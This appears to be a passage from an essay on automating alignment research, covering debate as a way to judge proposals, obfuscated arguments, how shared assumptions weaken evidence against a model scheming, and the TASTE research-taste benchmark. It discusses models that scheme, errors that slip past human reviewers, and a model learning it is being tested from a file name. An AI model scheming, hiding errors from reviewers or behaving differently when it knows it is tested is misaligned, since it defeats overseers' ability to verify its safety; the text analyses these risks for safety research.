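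Irving also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which makes the doubts it raises about debate more telling. They still list debate among the leading candidates, but they think some of the small questions will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much can be learned about a real misaligned model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one. Breaking up a problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

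They also argue that a case for safety usually isn't a deductive chain. It combines many uncertain results, which may share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. Each study would certainly find nothing if the model were innocent, and would have a 50% chance of finding nothing if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, in which case they would find nothing either way. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher, even though no study contains an error that a critic could point to. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give a similar case without them.)

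A long argument can mislead a judge even if it is deductive. Suppose it has 200 steps, and a careful reader would give each one a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 13%, so the reader should doubt the conclusion. But an honest critic may not know which step is wrong, and the judge will find any step the critic picks convincing. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument whose steps are slightly uncertain, because it would also reject many good ones.

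Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse as AI research moves towards concepts that people don't share. They also think that training models to satisfy human reviewers will leave mostly errors that reviewers can't see. Reviewers may miss other errors because no person would make them. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model would know it was being tested for scheming.

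Vacuous proposals are hard to attack for a different reason, since they may contain no claim to refute. This problem is easier to fix, because a debate could begin by requiring the defender to say what result would make them abandon the project and to define the terms used in that answer. The judge could then reject an evasive answer without understanding much about the topic.

Researchers can test whether any of this works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another looks for them with AI help. A similar test could use a mix of sound, subtly flawed and empty alignment proposals. A method would be worth adopting if it cut approvals of the flawed and empty proposals much more than approvals of the sound ones.

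### Keeping pace

Even with a reasonable judge, alignment research may not speed up as much as capabilities research, where success is usually easier to measure. Carlsmith accepts that alignment may be harder to evaluate, but he is somewhat reassured that weak evaluation also slows capabilities research and work such as finding new cancer treatments. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation. Carlsmith still worries that the improvements could come too late, and says that time, computing power and staff might run short even if automation worked, so he wants laboratories to be able to slow down.

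The results from the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built support optimism about automating alignment research on problems that people can measure. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" that automating part of alignment training could soon become practical. It adds that the tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

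A defender of automation can also point out that science has always had poor judges. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example too, but say that alignment can't rely on the same process, because a laboratory that wrongly decided a system was safe might deploy it before anyone found the mistake. Christiano replied to a similar argument by Yudkowsky that even if people have to get alignment right on the first *critical* try, they could still learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then.

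Both points seem correct, and they apply to different decisions. Choosing a bad project usually wastes months, and people can learn from it. Accepting a bad argument that a powerful system is safe could be impossible to undo. A laboratory could reasonably use a weak judge to decide what its agents try next, but not what to deploy. Some risk would remain, because a judge that kept choosing easy projects would also shape the evidence available for the deployment decision.

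### Would a better judge mostly help capabilities?

When Baig and colleagues announced TASTE on LessWrong, a reader objected that it looked almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. If so, a tool meant to help safety research keep up might speed up capabilities research instead.

In its reply, the TASTE team distinguishes taste on problems with a clear measure of success from taste on problems without one. Benchmarks for the first kind are easier to build, so laboratories will build them anyway and models will improve at it by default. That improvement may or may not carry over to problems like those in TASTE, and the benchmark is mainly meant to test whether it does. The team also doubts that training towards one benchmark of this kind improves judgement in general, because if it did, models would probably be much stronger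 already.

The reply concedes that taste may carry over more in future, and that a large collection of such benchmarks would help labs find training methods that generalise. Capabilities researchers could also copy TASTE's method of collecting expert preferences, though the team expects safety researchers to benefit more.

The objection is probably weak against TASTE itself, because with only 92 pairs, a laboratory that compared training methods by their scores would mostly be selecting for luck. The objection is stronger against a larger successor. The reply also creates a difficulty, because a judge trained on measurable work will be of much use for the rest of alignment only if taste carries over between problems, and in that case a better judge of alignment proposals will probably be a better judge of capabilities research too.
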